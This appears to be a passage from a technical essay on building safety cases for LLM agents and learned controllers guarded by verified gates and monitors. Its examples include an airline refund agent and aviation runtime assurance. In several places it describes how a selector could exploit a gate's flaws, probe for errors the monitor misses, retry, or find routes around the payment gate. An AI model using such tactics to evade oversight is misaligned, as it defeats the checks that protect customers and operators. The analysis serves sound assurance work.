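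Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the simple channel. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail on a random demand})\le p_A\,p_B.$$

If the simple channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. If it is imperfect, the worst case is that it fails whenever the complex channel does. Under this assumption, the system fails only if the simple channel is imperfect and the complex channel fails on this demand. Imperfection is a property of the whole channel, so it gives no information about whether this particular demand is hard. The two events are therefore independent once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, and these probabilities can be multiplied.

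In practice, both channels may share a cause of failure, such as a misunderstood requirement, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for this. With $C=10^{-5}$, $p_A=10^{-3}$ and $p_B=10^{-2}$, the bound is about

$$10^{-5}+10^{-3}\times10^{-2}=2\times10^{-5}.$$

Assessors are also unsure of $p_A$ and $p_B$. Littlewood and Rushby report a rule for this from related work, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which Littlewood and Povyakalo later published in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013). An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$, and 90% sure of the same for $p_B$, can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure rate is below $10^{-8}$.

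The product is an average over two cases. Leaving common causes aside, the example gives a 99% chance that the simple channel is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that the channel is imperfect and the system might fail on one demand in 1,000 for as long as it is in service.

### What remains when the selector chooses the demands

The same paper extends the result to a complex controller watched by a simple monitor, which resembles a selector behind a gate. An unverified selector weakens the result because it chooses the demands, so it can raise $p_A$ as high as 1. It can also break the independence. If developers trained the selector together with the gate, the selector may have learned to exploit any flaw in the gate, so an imperfect gate would make a harmful proposal more likely.

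In the worst case, only $p_B$ and the common causes remain in the bound, which rises in the example from $2\times10^{-5}$ to about 1%. That 1% applies to the system's whole life, however many proposals the selector makes, because a perfect gate never lets a harmful proposal through.

Much therefore depends on $p_B$, which is hard to justify. According to Littlewood and Rushby, testing can support values of $p_A$ down to about $10^{-4}$ if each input occurs exactly as often in testing as in real operation and the testers can reliably recognize a failure. Testing provides much weaker evidence of perfection. A single failure disproves it, but a flaw that affected one demand in a million would go undetected in 10,000 random tests 99% of the time.

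A formal proof is better evidence, but any one of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified protocols would make a channel imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $p_B$ between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

A monitor that works exactly as specified can still do harm if it checks the wrong thing. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was specified to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so when the aircraft actually rolled that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main instrument displays.

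### Learned parts that fail on the same inputs

Nobody can plausibly claim that a learned monitor is perfect, so its $p_B$ is effectively 1 and engineers can't use the theorem to claim that the monitor reduces the failure rate. They have to measure how often the monitor and the selector fail together. Two learned parts may well fail on the same inputs, because they may share training data, methods or even the underlying model.

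*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A more accurate monitor may therefore be more likely to share the selector's mistakes. When one model graded another's answers against its own, it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

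Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\phi$, the panel is worth about

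$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and $\phi=0.391$, this is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. Some sentence pairs are simply ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Other tests found similar overlap between models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These tasks differ from checking tool calls, so the exact figures may not apply there, but the results make independence a poor default assumption.

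The overlap is probably worst when a model checks its own work. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from outside. Suppose a selector makes a harmful proposal in 1% of runs, and its monitor misses 5% of errors that testers planted. Multiplying these rates gives a failure rate of 0.05%. If the monitor instead misses 64.5% of the selector's own errors, the failure rate is 0.645%, about 13 times higher. Han therefore recommends measuring the monitor on the selector's actual errors. Engineers would have to repeat the measurement after retraining either part, and it still wouldn't account for a selector that searched for errors the monitor misses or kept retrying.

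Combining different kinds of monitor can help. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, had a panel of models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, review proposed changes to cloud systems. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. He and Yu designed the scenarios themselves and left ambiguous ones out of these figures. Some panel members could also veto a change, so part of the improvement may come from stricter rules rather than more independent judgement.

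A monitor also needs to use the evidence it has. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to label them. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

For the booking agent, a short program that reads the flown status directly from the airline's database would not share the language model's training or rely on the model's account of the conversation. The program and the model could still fail together if the database record was wrong.

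## Writing the safety case

Every guarantee described so far has conditions, such as an accurate database or a payment system with a single entry point. A safety case sets out these conditions for a particular system, with the evidence that each holds.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers start from a claim about the system. If testing alone can't establish it, they split it into sub-claims, explain why these are enough together, and keep splitting until evidence directly supports each remaining sub-claim. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents its case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the reasoning that connects them, and circles for evidence. The evidence can be a proof, a test result or data that the system collects while it runs. A case must also state its assumptions. For the booking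 agent, these include which airline's policy applies.

A *modular* safety case links cases that different teams have written for separate parts. A payment provider might claim, for example, that it pays at most once for each reference number. The airline can rely on this claim in its own case only if it meets the provider's assumptions, such as never giving two payments the same number. The links work like contracts between components. Zheng and colleagues want such interfaces to specify units, how long information stays valid, and what a component reports when it can't determine the answer.

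In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each claim in a form that a program can check. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the version that engineers tested, so evidence about an old version cannot pass as evidence about a new one.

The rules for combining claims need their own justification. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and the pair receives the lower score as a conservative estimate. That estimate would not be conservative if an unverified selector chose which model answered. If the first model fails on 20% of inputs and the second on a different 40%, a selector that picked the failing model whenever there was one would get only 40% of the answers right.

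### A case for the booking agent

The claim is "no refund is paid without a valid cancelled reservation". A cancellation counts as valid if the airline's policy allowed it and entitled the customer to the money. The case covers fare refunds that customers request through the agent.

In this design, the language model can request a refund but cannot send money. The gate is a short conventional program with the only key that the payment service accepts. It reads the reservation record, tests the rule, works out the amount from the fare, and then either pays or passes the request to a member of staff. The rule says that every payment $p$ must come after a valid cancellation $c$ of the same reservation:

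$$\forall p\in\text{Paid}\;\;\exists c\in\text{ValidCancel}:\quad c\prec p,\quad c.\text{id}=p.\text{id}.$$

The table lists six sub-claims. None mentions the selector, but some of the evidence for them may come from observing one particular selector.

| Sub-claim | Mentions the selector? | Evidence that retraining could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is right: policy allows every payment that satisfies it | No | Reviews of the agent's past runs |
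| The tools meet their contracts | No | Failure rates from testing |
| Every payment passes the gate | No | Failed attempts by the old model to get around it |
| The gate is correct: it pays only if its records satisfy the rule | No | None, if the evidence is a proof |
| The gate's records match the world | No | Error rates measured on past requests |
| Refusal leaves a safe state | No | Tests of the refusals that the old model caused |

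To see why the main claim follows, suppose the airline pays a refund. The money went through the gate, because there is no other way out. The records showed a valid cancellation, because otherwise the gate would have blocked the payment. The records are accurate and the cancellation tool works, so the cancellation happened. The gate's rule is correct, so the airline's policy allows the refund.

The sub-claim about refusals belongs in the safety case because a gate that protected the airline's money by leaving customers stranded would not be acceptably safe. This argument does not use that sub-claim, since no money is paid out when a request is refused.

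**The rule is right.** The airline's policy team can review the rule clause by clause and compare its results with past staff decisions. A program can also generate short traces that satisfy the rule, and staff can check whether any of them should not have led to a refund. The strongest doubt is that the rule is missing a condition. As written, it allows two refunds for one cancelled reservation, because the same cancellation comes before both payments. It would also allow the upgrade-and-cancel trick, unless the definition of "valid" ruled it out.

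**The tools meet their contracts.** The cancellation tool must report success only if it has cancelled the reservation, and the refund tool must pay at most once for each reference number. The airline can prove this about its own code. It probably cannot inspect the payment provider's software, which may change without notice, so it has to rely on the provider's claims and on regular tests.

To support the claim that every payment passes the gate, engineers can list every key that the payment service accepts and try to pay with every other credential in the system. They can also compare the bank statement with the gate's log each day. The main doubt is whether there is a route that nobody listed, such as an old staff program with its own key, or a weakness that only a more capable model would find. The daily comparison would reveal a payment that bypassed the gate, but only after the money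 had gone.

**The gate is correct.** A machine-checked proof can show that the gate pays only if the records it has read satisfy the rule. The proof has to cover simultaneous requests, because if two requests for the same refund arrive together, the gate might find no earlier payment for either and pay both. A crash also has to count as a refusal. Tests should concentrate on the code that connects the gate to the database and the payment service, since Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in their study in code of this kind.

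**The records match the world.** This sub-claim is probably the weakest part of the case. The airline can measure how long its systems take to record that a passenger has boarded, and check a sample of refunds against boarding data a week later. But a low error rate in the sample would not show that errors would stay rare if the selector, or a dishonest customer, made requests just after boarding. It would be better to hold each refund for 24 hours and then check the records again. If the airline can show that every boarding is recorded within that time, the sub-claim holds however the selector times its requests.

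**Refusal leaves a safe state.** Engineers can list every point where the gate might refuse and show that each has a checked way to finish or undo the task. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a similar "safe halt" for an agent that diagnoses vehicle faults. If a check fails, the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and refers the problem to a person. Staff who handle these referrals need to see the records themselves, because if they rely on the language model's summary, it could lead them to pay a refund that the gate had refused.

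An assessor with a 2% doubt about each of the five sub-claims behind the payment argument can be sure of only 90% confidence in the main claim, because those doubts can add up to 10%.

The claim also doesn't cover customers who deserve a refund and never get one. A claim that they all receive their money within a week would depend on the language model, or on staff who catch its omissions. Putting that claim in a separate module lets developers change the model without revisiting the argument about improper payments.

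### What to argue again after a change

| Change | What engineers must argue again | What can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Selector retrained | Tests of ways around the gate, any rates measured on the old model's calls, and all claims about completing tasks | The rule and all the proofs |
| Tool added | The new tool's contract, whether it can move money or change a record that the gate reads, whether it creates a way around the rule, and whether refusals are still safe | The gate's proof, if its code and records stay the same |
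| Rule edited | Whether the new rule is right, the gate's proof, and what happens to customers who are partway through a request | The tool contracts and the evidence that every payment passes the gate |
| Deployment changed | Whether every payment still passes the gate, how quickly records update, and whether the same policy and tool contracts apply | The gate's proof, if its assumptions still hold |

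The effects of a new tool are easy to underestimate. A tool for changing cabins never interacts with the payment service, but it might make a non-refundable ticket refundable. The effects of a change in deployment can be just as easy to underestimate, because a new payment provider may accept keys that the old one did not, even though the software is the same.

### Airworthiness rules and learned controllers

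US military airworthiness criteria (MIL-HDBK-516C) implicitly assume that engineers can verify a flight controller directly. According to Rowanhill and colleagues, verifying a neural network this way by conventional testing would take hundreds of billions of hours. They therefore worked out how a developer could satisfy the criteria by placing a control-barrier safety filter between the network and the aircraft.

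The conventional argument verifies properties of the controller, $C$, and the vehicle, $V$, and concludes that the aircraft has the required safety properties, $S$. The new argument adds properties of the filter, $R$, which allows simpler requirements $C'$ and $V'$ for the other two:

$$C \wedge V \;\therefore\; S \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad C' \wedge R \wedge V' \;\therefore\; S.$$

The safety case still involves the controller through $C'$, but its main claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network issues an unsafe command.

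Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex neural network could not practically meet by the usual methods. One requires developers to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards. The filter only partly satisfies this criterion, because it prevents only the hazards its constraints describe. The other requires a plan for verifying all the system's functions as engineers integrate them, and they found no limitation there.

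They count 51 pieces of evidence that a developer would need, although their breakdown by type adds up to 55. Eleven are proofs or other mathematical analysis. Much of the rest concerns simulations, expert reviews, and checks that the parts' assumptions and guarantees match. The paper describes an abstract design, so a developer would still have to collect this evidence for a real aircraft. They also ran out of time to analyse other important sections, including those on control behaviour. The US Air Force has separately issued guidance on applying the handbook's software section to AI.

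For civil aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The practice, written mainly for drones, sets requirements for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which must reach whatever level of assurance the aircraft's safety assessment requires. The unassured function can use commercial software whose source code is unavailable. Developers can also upgrade this function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible, which matches the first row of the table of changes. The practice does not cover how hardware and software are integrated, so a developer must argue separately that, for example, no other wire leads to the motors.

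### European and US guidance in 2026

European rules for AI in aviation are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), distinguishes four levels of AI, from background data analysis at Level 0 to operation with little or no human intervention at Level 3. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, where AI assists people or works with them. EASA planned to address reinforcement learning and generative AI later, so these specifications would not cover a planner like the drone's, which learned by trial and error.

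In June 2026, EASA published a draft of further technical guidance that does address reinforcement learning and Level 3. The comment period closed in August. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

EASA also applies a principle close to the argument for a gate. An AI-based tool that an aviation organization uses in its work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on the outputs without such checks. EASA states this principle for those tools, so it does not automatically extend to a learned controller on board an aircraft.

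US guidance is also incomplete. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires that AI be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a 2021–2024 project, assessed runtime assurance among other methods and found continuing uncertainty about how to certify learned systems. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds an argument from explicit premises for a system at the highest assurance level, which lines an aircraft up with the runway. ED-324, a joint European and US industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, was still a draft when EUROCAE, the European body involved, listed its target date as 31 December 2026.

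*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) nevertheless describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to approval for learned controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks themselves.

### GURU: one rule for a hierarchy of agents

*GURU*, the system that applies the Simplex pattern at several levels, also attempts to meet a common standard across industries. The paper draws five requirements from nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance:

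- A validated reference, such as a physics solver, makes the final decision.
- An independent check examines every consequential action before it happens.
- The system has explicit ways to deal with uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs.
- A person can override it.
- Developers document the whole life of the system.

The agents exchange records that state units, physical limits and sources, so the rules engine can catch a value in the wrong unit before an agent acts on it. The engine may block the action, start a fallback or call a person, depending on how serious the violation is. A learned model's confidence can help decide which proposals to examine first, but it never counts as proof that they are valid.

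In the largest engineering test, GURU set up airflow simulations for 100 aircraft shapes that were new to it. With one attempt each, the share that converged, or settled on a solution, rose from under 1% to 74%. In another test, its success rate at operating a scientific visualization program rose from 55% to 75%. These results show that a system with strict checks can still be useful, but they do not measure how often the checks prevented harm.

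An experiment that removed the symbolic rules comes closer to measuring the effect of the checks. On 312 aircraft surfaces, the simulation grids captured 98% of the thin layer of air next to the surface with the rules and 85% without them. However, this percentage measures grid quality, and removing either of two learned parts lowered it more, by 23 and 18 percentage points. The test also used an older grid generator. For reactor control, the most safety-critical use the paper discusses, several mechanisms are still research goals.

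Developers train, test and register each new GURU agent separately, and repeat earlier tests to check that existing abilities still work. That procedure suits a modular safety case. But repeating old tests would not reveal a harmful combination that the new agent makes possible, so the case also needs an argument about what the agents can do together.

### Can the selector be left out?

Some engineers would leave the selector out of the safety case entirely. The theorem by Wan and colleagues justifies this for a sound gate with a certified fallback, and the ASTM practice takes a similar approach. If the case depended on a large neural network behaving well, engineers might never finish it, and they would have to reopen it after every retraining.

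Others hold that safety is a property of the whole system, and that engineers should look for hazards there before deciding what to verify. Their main method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Analysts first list unacceptable losses and the hazards that could cause them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or continue it too long or stop it too soon.

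*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with a human-piloted one. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the first aircraft inside the test area. A separate monitor would check flight limits, and a safety pilot would be on board.

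Their analysis lists several dangers that a collision filter does not directly address. The network might make a manoeuvre that the lead pilot does not expect, force the lead aircraft to change course, or distract the safety pilot. All of these could happen while every command stays within the filter's limits.

Some desirable limits were also unsuitable for strict enforcement. For example, the aircraft flown by the network should stay out of the turbulent air behind the leader, but passing through it briefly may be harmless. Hobbs and colleagues planned to train the network to respect such limits and have the safety pilot watch for violations, so that part of the safety argument depends on the selector and the pilot.

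The refund case has a similar gap. Suppose the language model misunderstands a customer and cancels a refundable ticket that the customer wanted to keep. The airline then correctly pays the refund. All six sub-claims can be true even though the customer has lost the flight.

An analysis that began with the customer's losses would be more likely to find this hazard. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose starting this way for agents that call tools. They list everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then ask how the agent could damage what they value. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and reveals the reason to the user's colleagues. From this they derive a rule that emails must exclude any event details the recipient should not see.

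Doshi and colleagues then used Alloy, a program that searches for counterexamples in a formal model. It quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them, although it searched only traces up to a fixed length. The researchers have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

For the booking agent, the analysis might lead to a rule that the customer must confirm the exact reservation on a screen the language model does not control. Once this rule is written, engineers can argue that the gate enforces it without mentioning the model. Those who leave the selector out are therefore right about how to prove a stated rule, but the system-theoretic approach is better for identifying which rules are needed.

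Observing the selector's actual behaviour helps in that search. A recorded run exposed the upgrade-and-cancel trick. But a thousand runs without a new trick would not show that none exists, and STPA cannot prove that its list of hazards is complete either.

The two approaches can work together. The airworthiness case uses STPA as part of its evidence that the safety requirements are the right ones. Rowanhill, Hocking, Zutshi and Hobbs worked on both the airworthiness case and the hazard analysis of the formation flight.
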